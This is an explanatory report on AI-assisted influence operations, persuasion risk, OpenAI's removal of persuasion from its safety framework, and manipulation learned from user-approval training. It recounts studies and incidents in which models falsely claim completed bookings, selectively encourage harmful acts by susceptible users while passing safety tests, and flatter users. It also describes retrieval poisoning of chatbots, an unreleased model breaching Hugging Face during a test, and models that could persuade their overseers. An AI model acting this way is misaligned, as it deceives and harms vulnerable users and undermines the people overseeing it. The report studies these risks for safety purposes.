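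Distribution was the harder step in this case, but a model that wrote good English helped with it. The operators had to persuade only a few editors, whose outlets then reached the readers. The content and distribution arguments overlap because text that passes as a journalist's work can get an operation into an outlet that would reject a clumsy translation. A test of how far a model shifts the average reader's opinion would not capture this use.

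The ratings have risen since OpenAI's first report on such operations in May 2024. None of the five operations in that report scored above 2, according to Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops* (2024). The rise does not prove that AI is making operations more effective, because OpenAI chooses which cases to publish, sees only those that use its models, and catches only some of them. The Chinese unit also reported using models on its own computers. When ChatGPT refused to help plan the campaign against Takaichi, the operators apparently went ahead without it.

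### The sceptics' case

Nimmo told Michigan Public (2024) that AI lets operators write more and translate better, but does not solve their main problem of getting the result in front of people in a credible way. The academics Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier made a related argument in *Misinformation reloaded?* (2023). They thought fears that generative AI would increase the quantity, quality and personalisation of misinformation were overblown. A greater quantity adds only to the first of the six factors, and may make little difference when the internet already holds far more falsehoods than anyone could read.

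In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examine all 78 cases in *WIRED*'s database of political AI content from elections in 2024. They report that half of the cases were not deceptive, and they estimate that the deceptive ones would have been cheap to make without AI. An operator who can get the same effect from an edited photograph gains little from a deepfake. They advise paying more attention to the demand for misinformation than to the supply.

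The argument that distribution limits influence operations more than content does is strong for single images and clips, whose influence depends far more on reaching an audience than on the quality of the model. It applies less to conversation. Without AI, an operation would have to pay people to hold a million private conversations, which would be expensive. A database of known cases also would not include a covert text campaign that nobody noticed.

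*Generative Propaganda* (2025) disputes part of the sceptics' explanation. It finds that influencers, political consultants and other creators often make their use of AI obvious, or use it to promote someone, because deception carries legal and reputational risks. It identifies social context as a key limit on whether content resonates or spreads, in contrast to explanations based on quality, cost and distribution. On this account, a large following would not be enough if the message did not suit its audience. Foreign operators who hide behind false names have less reputation to lose than a local consultant, so they may be more willing to deceive.

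*Don't Panic (Yet)* (Simon and Altay, 2025) concluded that generative AI did not have the outsized effects many people predicted for the 2024 elections, and that traditional sources of influence mattered more. Brookings' *When it comes to understanding AI's impact on elections* agrees that the worst predictions failed but objects that there are too few data for firm conclusions either way. The objection is fair, because the absence of a catastrophe does not rule out smaller effects, but it is not evidence that there were any. The models of 2024 were also less capable than today's.

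### What happens when a campaign does reach people

Even large, well-funded campaigns may change few votes. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) combined 40 field experiments and found an average effect of zero on which candidate Americans chose in general elections. It also reported nine new experiments, which increased the statistical evidence on personal contact tenfold and again had an average effect of zero.

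Field experiments are important here because they study real voters during real campaigns. The campaigns reached these voters but failed to change their choice, so the difficulty lay in changing minds, not in distribution. If hardly anyone can change voters' minds, AI accounts with millions of followers would also achieve little.

Kalla and Broockman found two exceptions, according to a summary by PoliSciData. Campaigns persuaded voters when a candidate held unusually unpopular positions and the campaign invested heavily in identifying persuadable voters. They also had an effect when they contacted people long before the election and researchers measured the result immediately, although this early persuasion tended to fade. Vote choices in a US general election are probably among the hardest opinions to change, since most voters know which party they support and hear from both sides. People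 in Peru may have much less fixed views about Ukraine, so finding no effect in US elections does not show that a campaign about Ukraine would have none in Peru.

The first exception also suggests how AI might help. In *What Campaigns Need to Know about the Difficulty of Persuading*, Kalla and Broockman (2017) describe how Working America ran early experiments to find groups of voters its canvassers could persuade. In one state, targeting these groups added 5.6 votes per 100 conversations in the presidential race, compared with targeting based on polls, experience and intuition. A chatbot could run many such trials cheaply, although the campaign would still need enough people to take part. The Chinese group behind "Data Center Bandwagon", a campaign against US data centres, has already recommended a similar approach in a report, which proposed repeatedly testing topics, formats and audiences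 on Facebook.

### How AI could supply the audience

Schroeder and colleagues argue in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (*Science*, 2026) that groups of AI agents could take over much of the distribution. An agent is a model that carries out a series of actions by itself, such as reading a forum, replying and returning the next day. Such a swarm could run many accounts with separate personalities, join existing communities and coordinate what the accounts say. Readers might then believe that a fringe opinion is widespread, and people are often swayed by what others seem to think.

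In the six-step model, a swarm would mostly raise the second and third factors. A convincing account with a year of chat about football may last longer and reach more people than one that posts slogans from its first day. This now takes a lot of labour. The Chinese law enforcement user claimed that 300 operators worked on such campaigns in one province. In Trolling Stone, the people running the fake accounts were told to post 20 times a day from each account and send daily progress updates. Agents could do most of this work for a small fraction of the cost.

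The article warns of a possible development, and OpenAI's reports contain only early steps towards it. OpenAI reports that the operators of Data Center Bandwagon asked ChatGPT for code to automate logins and manage interactions across several platforms. They also had it write and edit work reports on building lifelike personas, keeping backup accounts and using Facebook's groups, advertisements and recommendation system to gain reach. OpenAI found no evidence of meaningful breakout. This shows that operators want AI to help with distribution, but not that it already does so effectively.

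Automating an influence operation doesn't guarantee that real people will see it. A thousand accounts that mostly reply to one another reach almost no one. Their best chance of finding an audience is probably to post where people already gather, such as a local group or the comments under a popular video. Platforms can respond by looking for coordination between accounts, though this will be harder if each account writes differently and posts at different times.

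Operators can also buy an audience through advertising, then use AI to help hold its attention and persuade it. In the "Date Bait" scam, criminals probably based in Cambodia used paid social media advertisements to reach Indonesian men interested in golf, yachts or fine dining. The advertisements led to a chatbot that posed as a flirtatious receptionist, and people using ChatGPT later took over. Messages from the scammers suggest that they dealt with hundreds of targets at a time and took thousands of dollars a day, although OpenAI could not verify this. This method suits fraud better than political campaigning, because a fraudster can profit from a few victims while a campaign usually needs to change many minds.

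Operators can also plant content for chatbots to repeat. Many chatbots search the web before they answer, so if operators publish many articles on a subject that few others write about, a chatbot may retrieve them and restate their claims. The user then sees neither the suspicious website nor the fake author. Nearly 100 articles in real outlets could be useful for this purpose even if hardly anyone read them directly. The method should work best on obscure questions, because planted articles on a well-covered subject have to compete with many reliable ones. How accurately chatbots search and select sources therefore matters more here than how persuasive they are.

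Chatbots already have hundreds of millions of users, who choose to open them and read the answers. Suppose one million people ask a chatbot about a disputed issue and get slanted answers. At the persuasion rates from the hypothetical campaign, one in fifty would change their mind and one in five of those would stay persuaded, a total of 4,000 people. Doubling persuasiveness would add another 4,000, compared with four in that campaign. The case for testing a model's persuasiveness is therefore much stronger for a widely used chatbot than for a tool that writes posts for accounts without followers.

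An outside operator can influence what ChatGPT or Gemini answers only indirectly, for instance by planting content. The company that owns the chatbot can control its answers directly, though it may or may not have a reason to do so. Before the 2024 elections, Brookings' *Misunderstood mechanics* argued that many fears were overblown but that AI would still change how misinformation is produced and spread. Chatbots that answer political questions are a good example of the change in how it spreads, because they both write the content and deliver it to the reader.

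### What it costs to persuade one person

*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose to Democratic Societies* (Chen et al., 2025) estimates the cost per persuaded voter, which reflects both reach and persuasiveness. In two survey experiments with 10,417 people, chatbots were about as persuasive as real campaign advertisements once people were exposed to them. The researchers then simulated a campaign that also had to pay for exposure, and estimated a cost of $48 to $74 per persuaded voter with a chatbot and $100 with traditional methods.

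The cost of persuading one person is the cost of getting someone to take part divided by the share of participants who change their mind. If an operation pays $3 in advertising for each person who clicks and starts a conversation, and 5% of them are persuaded, each persuaded person costs $3 ÷ 0.05 = $60. Generating the model's text at three cents per conversation would add only 60 cents to that, so almost all the money again goes to getting people's attention. If only one in five stays persuaded, each lasting change costs $300.

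Such estimates assume that the people who agree to chat resemble the participants in the experiments, but someone who clicks on a political chatbot may already agree with it. The estimates also assume that the price per person stays the same as a campaign grows, but the most willing people come first and later ones cost more. Chen and colleagues conclude that campaigns can currently scale up traditional methods much more easily than chatbots. If traditional contact has no effect in a general election, as Kalla and Broockman estimate, spending money on it wins no votes there, and the $100 figure applies only where persuasion works.

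Even with these assumptions, the estimate suggests a moderate saving. Rybar's most ambitious proposal for interference in Africa had an estimated annual budget of up to $600,000. At $60 per person, that budget would be enough to persuade 10,000 people, compared with 6,000 at $100. That could decide a close local election, but usually not a national one.

### Observations that would favour each side

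The evidence so far favours the view that distribution limits most covert operations on social media. More comparisons like the six tweets would strengthen that view, especially if researchers posted the same text from accounts with different followings. It would also be stronger if operations adopted much better models but still got only a handful of views, or if they kept spending on established outlets and local staff after agents became cheap.

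The view that content, rather than distribution, limits influence operations would gain support if new AI-controlled accounts built large human audiences without advertisements, bought followers or help from real journalists. It would also gain support if automated accounts survived longer or if each genuine follower cost less to gain. To measure the effect of planted content, researchers could ask chatbots the questions that ordinary users ask and check how often the answers repeat claims from known operations. Questions that name the false claim would overstate the problem, because few users would ask them.

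Most of these observations require data that only the platforms have, such as how many real people saw a post and which accounts the same operator controls. OpenAI's reports cannot replace that data. A swarm that ran on open models and passed for ordinary users would not appear in them, so its absence is only weak evidence that no such swarm exists. By contrast, the researcher Darren Linvill told KJZZ that the Russian operatives in Latin America gave themselves away partly by asking ChatGPT to write up their work.

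## Whether manipulation can cause catastrophic harm

An influence operation can reach a large audience and change some minds without doing the kind of damage that frontier safety frameworks exist to prevent. OpenAI relied on this distinction when it dropped persuasion from its framework on 15 April 2025. The updated *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers only severe harm, meaning thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. OpenAI said it set this high bar so that the worst risks would get the most attention, and that it handles many lesser harms by other means.

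### What OpenAI decided and why

OpenAI makes a capability a Tracked Category only if the risk it creates meets five criteria, which OpenAI based partly on a framework by Meta. One criterion refers to a threat model, an account of who or what might cause a harm and how.

| Criterion | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Plausible | Someone can identify a causal path from frontier AI to severe harm |
| Measurable | OpenAI can find or build tests that closely track the potential for that harm |
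| Severe | A plausible threat model in the area ends in severe harm |
| Net new | Without frontier AI, existing tools (such as those of 2021) could not produce the outcome at that scale, at that cost or for that actor |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | People feel the harm at once, or it is inevitable because no feasible remedy exists |

OpenAI wrote that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion", but did not say which criteria they fail. It argued that many of the challenges need solutions "at a systemic or societal level". Even if that is true, none of the five criteria concerns who is best placed to respond. A pandemic also needs a society-wide response, but OpenAI tracks biological weapons. Its guidelines for the most dangerous biological capabilities include contributing to pandemic preparedness.

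OpenAI did not make persuasion a Research Category either. These categories cover capabilities that do not meet the criteria but could still cause or contribute to severe harm. OpenAI listed five: long-range autonomy, deliberate underperformance on tests, autonomous replication, undermining safeguards, and nuclear and radiological weapons. Two of these include parts of the old persuasion category. Long-range autonomy includes social engineering (tricking people into giving away access or information), and undermining safeguards includes deception. But both concern what a model does on its own or to its overseers, so neither covers a propagandist who uses a model to write to the public.

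OpenAI left persuasion to its rules for model behaviour and political use and to its investigations of misuse. The framework also says that the company studies how models persuade people and form relationships with them, works with C2PA, a coalition that develops technical standards for recording where media came from, and supports state bills on the subject in Florida and California. A record of origin can reveal that software made a picture, but it does little to counter a chatbot's arguments, since people who talk to a chatbot usually know that a machine is writing.

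### Reactions to the removal

In October 2023, two months before the first framework appeared, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on X that he expected AI to become capable of superhuman persuasion well before it was superhuman at general intelligence, and that this might lead to "some very strange outcomes". If he was right about the order, developers should start testing for persuasion early. But he didn't say the outcomes would be catastrophic.

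Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, collected reactions for *Fortune* the day after the change. Oren Etzioni, founder of an organisation offering tools against AI-manipulated content, called the change a mistake given the growing persuasive power of language models, and wondered whether OpenAI was simply chasing revenue. Courtney Radsch, a senior fellow at Brookings, objected that OpenAI had ignored context, arguing that persuasion may be "existentially dangerous" to children, people who know little about AI, or people in authoritarian states.

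Radsch objects mainly to how high OpenAI sets the threshold. A chatbot that talks one teenager into self-harm causes terrible harm, but not on the scale of thousands of deaths. So someone can agree with her about the danger and still think OpenAI applied its own definition correctly.

Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology said it would be troubling if companies gave risks a lower priority just as their models came closer to posing them. The timing fits her concern, because OpenAI had already rated several models medium for persuasion, one level below the rating that would block a release. But the timing doesn't establish OpenAI's motive.

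An AI safety researcher outside OpenAI, speaking anonymously to Goldman and Kahn, defended the decision. He thought it reasonable to handle malicious persuasion through terms of service, because it is hard to measure in tests before release and the risk is more "amorphous and ambivalent" than that of a chemical attack or cyberattack. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe was more neutral. He suggested that OpenAI might now see persuasion as a matter for society and regulators, or for its own usage rules, and noted that the role of AI persuasion in politics was still contested.

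### The five criteria applied to persuasion

OpenAI did not give its reasoning for each criterion, so what follows is a reconstruction. Plausibility is the easiest criterion to satisfy because it requires only an identifiable causal path. For example, a campaign of AI-written rumours could turn one ethnic group against another. This path depends on the choices of many people, any of whom may ignore the rumours, whereas a pathogen infects people whatever they think of it. That makes the outcome less likely, but still plausible. OpenAI accepts an equally indirect path for AI self-improvement. It is concerned that faster research could create new dangers more quickly than the company can find and control them, but it does not explain how people would then die.

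Severity is harder to establish, because the definition covers only deaths, grave injuries and financial losses. A stolen election or the end of a free press would not count in itself, although Shevlane and colleagues' broader notion of extreme harm would have covered both. Persuasion can therefore meet this criterion only if what people do afterwards causes one of the listed harms.

False beliefs can kill thousands of people. KFF, a US health policy organisation, estimated in 2022 that vaccination could have prevented about 234,000 deaths from COVID-19 among American adults between June 2021 and March 2022. Many of these people refused a vaccine for reasons unrelated to misinformation. But if misinformation accounted for even one death in twenty, it caused about 11,700 deaths. The best counterargument is that responsibility for those deaths is spread across politicians, broadcasters and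 thousands of private individuals. A threat model for one AI system would have to show that the system could add thousands of deaths to those others were already causing.

Whether manipulation meets the net-new criterion depends largely on the actor. Governments ran large influence operations before 2021. A million conversations of 14 minutes each take about 233,000 hours, or a year's work for 130 people. A Chinese user claimed that 300 operators were working in one province, and that many people could finish the conversations in about five months. A state therefore doesn't need AI for a million conversations. Without AI, a hundred million would take 13,000 people a year, which few governments could organise in secret. A group of ten could not manage even a million without AI.

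OpenAI's definition includes these differences of scale, cost and actor. An increase in an existing harm can apparently also count as new, since one of the risks behind OpenAI's "high" threshold for cybersecurity is a greater volume of existing kinds of attack. On the same reading, harm from persuasion seems to count as new.

Measurability is a more serious obstacle. OpenAI had measured persuasion for more than a year, but the criterion requires tests that closely track the potential for severe harm. Shifting opinions by some points on a scale, or getting a few dollars from GPT-4o in a game, is weak evidence that a model could help cause a massacre.

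OpenAI may well have had in mind the remaining requirement, that harm be instantaneous or irremediable. Opinions usually change slowly, so journalists, courts and political opponents have time to respond. Google DeepMind expects harm from manipulation to develop more slowly than other severe harm, although it still has a threshold for manipulation. In experiments, the effects of persuasion mostly fade, and a quick rebuttal can reverse them.

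However, this result depends on which outcome is assessed. A false belief often forms gradually and can be reversed, but a killing it leads to is as immediate and final as any other. For biological weapons, OpenAI assesses the attack, not the moment when a terrorist learns how to grow a pathogen. By the same logic, it should assess what persuaded people do. The risk is still reduced, though not eliminated, because others have a chance to intervene before belief leads to violence, and a campaign aimed at the public is easier to notice than work in a hidden laboratory.

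On this reading, OpenAI had a reasonable case for not making persuasion a Tracked Category, mostly because persuasion is hard to measure. Its decision not to make persuasion a Research Category is much harder to explain. OpenAI says a capability can go in that category if it needs more research before anyone can measure it rigorously, or if progress in it could weaken the safeguards against other risks. Both grounds seem to apply. OpenAI's safeguards rely partly on human reviewers and investigators, and a model that could persuade them to make exceptions would weaken those safeguards. OpenAI also acknowledges in the framework that it may need safeguards against harms that have never occurred, so the lack of a catastrophe so far cannot explain the omission.

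### The argument for catastrophe

The case for treating manipulation as a catastrophic risk needs four premises:

1. Models can substantially shift what people believe or do.
2. Someone can use this ability on very many people, or on a few powerful ones.
3. The shift leads to severe harm.
4. Society cannot correct it in time.

Experiments support the first premise well for opinions but only weakly for actions. Models have shifted opinions by ten points or more, but the most consequential action in these experiments was giving away part of a £1 bonus. Ethical rules prevent researchers from testing whether a model could talk people into violence.

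The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argues in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) that people are much harder to fool than most of us think. He says propaganda works mainly when it fits what its audience already believes, and that people become more careful when a mistake would hurt them. The AI experiments do not refute him, because he also holds that people respond to good arguments, and models supply plenty of arguments that look good. If he is right, though, models should have less influence when the action they request involves more risk or sacrifice, as the actions needed for a catastrophe usually do.

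The second premise has two versions, one about manipulating a mass audience and the other about manipulating a few powerful people. Covert campaigns on social media struggle to reach a mass audience, so the first version applies better to someone who controls a popular chatbot or a large media outlet. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the use of AI for manipulation outside the laboratory as documented but not yet widespread, and says it may grow as models improve. A campaign against a few powerful people needs access only to them, but advisers, rivals and rules limit what such people can do alone.

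There is no experimental evidence for the third premise, and such evidence would be almost impossible to obtain. The premise rests on historical cases, in which the effects of propaganda are hard to separate from those of poverty, fear, weapons and orders from above.

The fourth premise depends on whether harm arrives before the correction. In the comparison with debaters and canvassers, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 over five to ten months. If it faded at a steady rate, it halved every two to four months. At that rate, a campaign in the last week before a vote would keep nearly all its effect, while one that ended a year earlier would keep very little. However, the rate varies between studies.

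One critic of the removal pointed out that a campaign can also persuade people not to stop it, or not to admit that anything needs correcting. A model at OpenAI's former critical level, able to convince almost anyone to act against their interest, could presumably also convince people that it had no such ability.

This matters for anyone who tries to put numbers on the argument, because each premise has to be judged on the assumption that the earlier ones are true. Nobody has good figures, but suppose for illustration that the first premise has a probability of 0.9 over some period. Given the premises before it, the second has a probability of 0.3, the third 0.05 and the fourth 0.2. The product is 0.0027, or about one in 370. But a model persuasive enough to start a catastrophe may also be persuasive enough to dissuade the people who would stop it. Raising the last figure from 0.2 to 0.8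 for this reason makes the risk four times as large, about one in 93.

Present models are far from that level, so the critic's point is about future systems. It is still relevant, because OpenAI wrote the framework to prepare for models more capable than those it had.

### Five scenarios

#### A decided election

George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the US presidency, by 537 votes in 2000. If 269 of his voters had switched to Al Gore, Gore would have won. Persuading that many voters would cost about $16,000 at $60 each, which is roughly what Chen and colleagues estimated for chatbots. Even if the effect faded over time, it would need to last only until polling day.

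The calculation makes manipulation look easier than it would be, because the manipulator would have to know in advance which state would be so close and would face opponents with the same tools. Kalla and Broockman's field experiments also suggest that the price could be far higher in a presidential race. Still, an AI campaign could plausibly decide a very close election. For this to be severe harm in OpenAI's sense, the winner's decisions would have to cause thousands more deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars more in damage than the loser's would have, and nobody could establish that before the vote. Many people would call a stolen election a catastrophe anyway, but they disagree with OpenAI about what counts as severe, which evidence about persuasion can't settle.

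#### Incitement to mass violence

From August 2017, Myanmar's army drove more than 700,000 Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, into Bangladesh. A United Nations fact-finding mission considered an estimate of 10,000 deaths conservative. *The New York Times* reported in 2018 that hundreds of military personnel had secretly run Facebook pages and accounts that spread hatred of the Rohingya. The mission called Facebook a useful instrument for people who wanted to spread hate, but said that how far posts had led to violence still needed independent examination.

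The mass killing in Myanmar meets OpenAI's standard of severity and involved no generative AI, so it is evidence for both sides of the dispute. It is a precedent for online propaganda accompanying such killing, but it also shows that an army could spread that propaganda with the tools of the time, and soldiers under orders did much of the killing.

The evidence on cause and effect is better for Rwanda. The economist David Yanagizawa-Drott (2014) compared villages that could receive RTLM, a radio station that called for the killing of Tutsi during the 1994 genocide, with villages where hills blocked the signal. He attributed about a tenth of the violence to the station's broadcasts. At least half a million people died, so if the broadcasts caused the same share of the deaths, they caused 50,000 or more.

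This scenario makes the strongest case of the five that persuasion can cause severe harm. AI would mostly change who could attempt it. A militia of a dozen people could produce local-language propaganda that once took hundreds of staff, and could answer each reader individually. It would still need an audience, and in both countries armed groups were ready to act. Persuasion seems most dangerous where such groups already exist, and testing the model alone cannot identify those places. A developer could monitor use of its model more closely in those countries, but this would not help with copies it doesn't host.

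#### A financial panic

In April 2013 hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and announced that explosions at the White House had injured Barack Obama. Shares in the S&P 500 index lost about $136 billion within minutes. They recovered almost as quickly once the agency denied the story, and hardly anyone suffered lasting damage. The hoax needed only a trusted account and a single sentence, so a more persuasive writer would have added little.

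Bank runs do more lasting harm. Customers of Silicon Valley Bank withdrew $42 billion on 9 March 2023, as alarm spread through private messages and social media. The US government guaranteed all the bank's deposits three days later. The alarm was justified, because the bank had made large losses on its bonds. A rumour about a sound bank would be easier to refute. The US deposit insurer initially estimated its own cost at about $20 billion. That is well short of hundreds of billions but would exceed the $1 billion in OpenAI's later compliance document.

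A panic fits the "instantaneous" criterion better than any other harm from persuasion. It would probably have to spread to many banks to meet OpenAI's threshold, which is likely only if many are already weak. Authorities can also suspend trading or guarantee deposits without first changing anyone's mind.

#### A manipulated official

An Iraqi defector code-named Curveball told German intelligence that Iraq had mobile biological weapons laboratories. Colin Powell, the US secretary of state, repeated the claim to the UN Security Council in February 2003, six weeks before the invasion of Iraq. Curveball admitted in 2011 that he had lied. The war killed more than 100,000 people. The US government had other reasons for going to war, but the case shows that false claims can pass through institutions whose job is to check them, even when some intelligence officers have doubts, if leaders want to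 believe them.

Average effects are a poor measure of this kind of risk. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of persuading any one official to do something disastrous. It might look harmless on an opinion scale, but if it tries 200 officials and their decisions are independent, the chance that at least one agrees is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%.

An official who asks a chatbot for advice every day is easier to influence than one who receives an email from a stranger. The usual limits on distribution hardly apply, because the official already consults the chatbot. But most officials cannot cause a disaster alone, and one who notices an attempt at manipulation can warn the others. No experiment in the literature discussed so far tested models on senior officials or over months of private advice.

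#### Slow erosion of shared knowledge

People might gradually lose the ability to agree on basic facts as many models and users each add a little misleading material. This could eventually lead to deaths, for instance if half a country refused to believe the next epidemic was real. But the harm would not occur at any single moment, so it would fail the "instantaneous" test and could qualify only as irremediable.

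Simon and Altay's work on the 2024 elections gives some reason to doubt that AI is already causing this process. The same models can also correct false beliefs, so the direction of the overall effect is uncertain. Surveys over many years would detect the process better than testing each new model before release, because each model might add very little to the effect of earlier ones. OpenAI's argument that persuasion needs society-level solutions fits this scenario best. It fits the manipulation of an official or a campaign of incitement much less well, because one capable model could make a difference in those cases.

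### The rewrite announced in 2026

OpenAI may revisit the matter, because it said on 18 August 2026 that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company thinks the framework, most of which dates from December 2023, no longer fits the systems it is building. OpenAI decided to rewrite it because an upcoming model, Astra, might have reached the critical level for cybersecurity, and because another unreleased model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. The reported reasons did not include persuasion.

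OpenAI does not seem to have published the new version of its Preparedness Framework by early November 2026. *Path to Astra*, from 1 September, still used the existing framework to rate Astra critical for cybersecurity. Four weeks later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* described work on a framework for documenting the safety of training runs, which may or may not be the same project. The posts on OpenAI's *Safety* page from 7 October to 9 November do not include a new Preparedness Framework. Persuasion therefore appears to remain outside the framework, and it is unknown whether the new version will bring it back.

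In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework again before any model reached a critical level, but Astra reached that level before the update. OpenAI could at least anticipate this because it was testing the model's cyber capabilities. According to Goldman and Kahn, it no longer assesses persuasion before release. It would therefore be more likely to learn of a dangerous increase in persuasive ability only after people had begun using the model.

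## Misuse, misalignment and commercial incentives as causes of manipulation

Manipulation by a model can serve the aims of a user, the model itself or the company that runs it. Most catastrophe scenarios involve *misuse*, in which somebody, such as a fraudster, uses a model to manipulate people. In *misalignment*, a model manipulates its users because its training rewarded it for doing so, and the manipulation serves an aim that the model picked up in training and its developer did not intend. This aim need not involve a plan. It can be whatever the training taught the model to achieve, such as a high rating. Manipulation can also serve a company's *commercial incentives*, such as longer sessions or more purchases.

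Distinguishing these causes is useful because it indicates who would want the manipulation to stop. A company usually gains little from fraudsters and can side with their victims. It will also want to correct a fault in training if it notices one. But if manipulation raises revenue, the company may knowingly leave it in place, so someone else has to supply the safeguard.

### Fraud and romance scams

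Fraud does not need a mass audience, and its victims may not know that a model wrote to them. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center puts 2025 losses at $929 million for confidence and romance scams, in which the fraudster typically poses as a friend or lover. Investment scams cost $8.6 billion, more than any other type of crime it recorded.

The centre's report on 2025 was the first in its 25 years to include a section on AI. It counted 22,364 complaints that involved AI, with losses of $893 million, according to SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026). These losses averaged about $40,000 per AI-related complaint and made up about 4% of the $20.9 billion lost in all complaints. Investment scams accounted for $632 million of the AI-related losses, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*.

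The FBI says the true losses could be higher because many victims cannot tell whether AI was involved. AI's small share of investment fraud could mean that most victims fail to recognise it, as iTnews infers, or that most of these fraudsters did not use it. The loss figure may also overstate what AI added, since some of the frauds would have succeeded anyway. Part of it presumably comes from fake voices and videos, which depend little on a model's skill in argument. ASIS International reports that the FBI warned about both chat generators and deepfakes, especially when fraudsters play on emotions to make victims panic and act quickly.

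Training models to refuse fraudulent requests helps only a little, because a love letter written for a scam looks like any other love letter. The company that hosts the model can look for patterns across an account, such as the same declaration of love written to forty people. Neither safeguard stops a fraudster who runs an open model, but a bank can still delay an unusual transfer, whatever software wrote the messages that led to it.

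### How training on approval can reward manipulation

Developers train models partly on people's ratings of the models' answers. The ratings are meant to reward helpful and honest answers, but people also approve of flattery and of lies they don't detect. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested what happens when a model is trained directly on its users' approval.

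The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model whose safety training made it behave well in most of their tests. It answered users simulated by other models, which gave each conversation a thumbs up or a thumbs down. They then trained it to give approved replies more often and disapproved ones less often, and repeated the process until approval stopped rising.

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. When a booking tool failed, the model learned to claim that it had booked the trip, since users could not see the error and disliked being told about errors. When acting as a therapist, it learned to encourage users who wanted to take drugs, steal or commit violence.

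In these runs every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour, which is unrealistic for therapy. The researchers therefore repeated the therapy test with a mix of users, only some of whom approved of harmful encouragement. The descriptions of these users suggested that they were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot. Even when such users made up just 2% of the population, the model learned to encourage their harmful wishes while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The result did not depend on the exact descriptions and held even when they did not mention gullibility.

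Training on user approval favours such targeting because it wins more approval than treating all users alike. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 users approve only if the model encourages a harmful plan, and the other 980 approve only if it advises against the plan. A model that advises everybody against the plan gets 980 approvals, and one that encourages everybody gets 20. A model that can tell the two groups apart, and encourages only the 20, gets all 1,000. Approval rises only from 98% to 100%, but training rewards any increase.

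The problem is hard to detect because the model treats 98% of users well. On standard tests for toxic language and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear), the model trained with 2% susceptible users scored no worse than the original.

Attempts to fix the problem had mixed results. Adding ordinary safety examples improved the model's scores on safety tests but did little to reduce the therapist's harmful behaviour, even when they made up 75% of the training data. In another attempt, before each round of training, a second model removed conversations it judged harmful. This stopped the booking assistant from lying about completed bookings, but it learned to talk users out of travelling instead.

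Williams and colleagues used only simulated users, which they designed to reward harmful replies. Their experiment therefore shows that training can teach a model to find and exploit susceptible people, but not how common such people are or how strongly their ratings would affect a commercial model.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A related problem occurred in ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. On 25 April 2025, ten days after dropping persuasion from its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company changed the model's instructions on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

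The update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward in training. In an early assessment, OpenAI said it believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. Because several things changed at once, the episode does not show how much the ratings contributed.

Before the release, the model had done well in automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI trusted the users' reaction. None of OpenAI's release tests tracked sycophancy, and the safety tests that could block a release focused mostly on malicious users. The tests in OpenAI's former persuasion category would probably have missed the problem too, because they measured how well a model could persuade when instructed to, and this model was sycophantic without being instructed.

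Sycophancy is not always manipulation, and El-Sayed and colleagues rank flattery as only an intermediate risk. But a model that encourages an angry person to act on impulse may well be exploiting a weakness in that person's reasoning, even if its developer did not intend this.

### What users approve of in real conversations

Anthropic has data on how real users rate conversations that could harm them. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used Claude models to classify 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025. They looked for *disempowerment potential*, meaning that a conversation could lead users to believe falsehoods, hand over moral judgements or act against their own values. They screened out users with malicious aims, so misuse does not explain what they found.

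About one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%) had severe potential to distort the user's view of reality. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 such conversations daily. In these cases, the model more often confirmed what users already believed, for instance that intelligence agencies were stalking them, and only rarely invented facts. The users kept asking for confirmation. Moderate or severe potential of any kind was much more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle (about 8%) than in those about software (below 1%).

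The researchers also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm got a thumbs up more often than average. Ratings were well below average when there were signs that users had acted against their own values, such as regret over sending a message the model had drafted, but above average when users had come to believe something false. Developers could therefore find some of the harm by asking users again later, but not the harm that users never notice.

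In a further test, the researchers used a reward model based on people's preferences to choose among up to 32 replies to artificial prompts. The model neither strongly encouraged disempowering replies nor reliably discouraged them.

The study comes partly from the company whose product it examines, and one of that company's models classified the conversations, although over 95% of its ratings were within one severity level of a human's. The researchers also analyzed each conversation separately, so they usually could not see what users did afterwards. The figures mostly describe potential for harm and may not apply to other chatbots.

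When training has accidentally rewarded manipulation, the obvious safeguards are to give users' ratings less weight and to test how the model treats susceptible people who have not asked for manipulation. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests and to treat behavioural problems as grounds for blocking a release. Researchers also worry that a more capable model with aims of its own could influence the people meant to oversee it.

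### Companion apps that resist a goodbye

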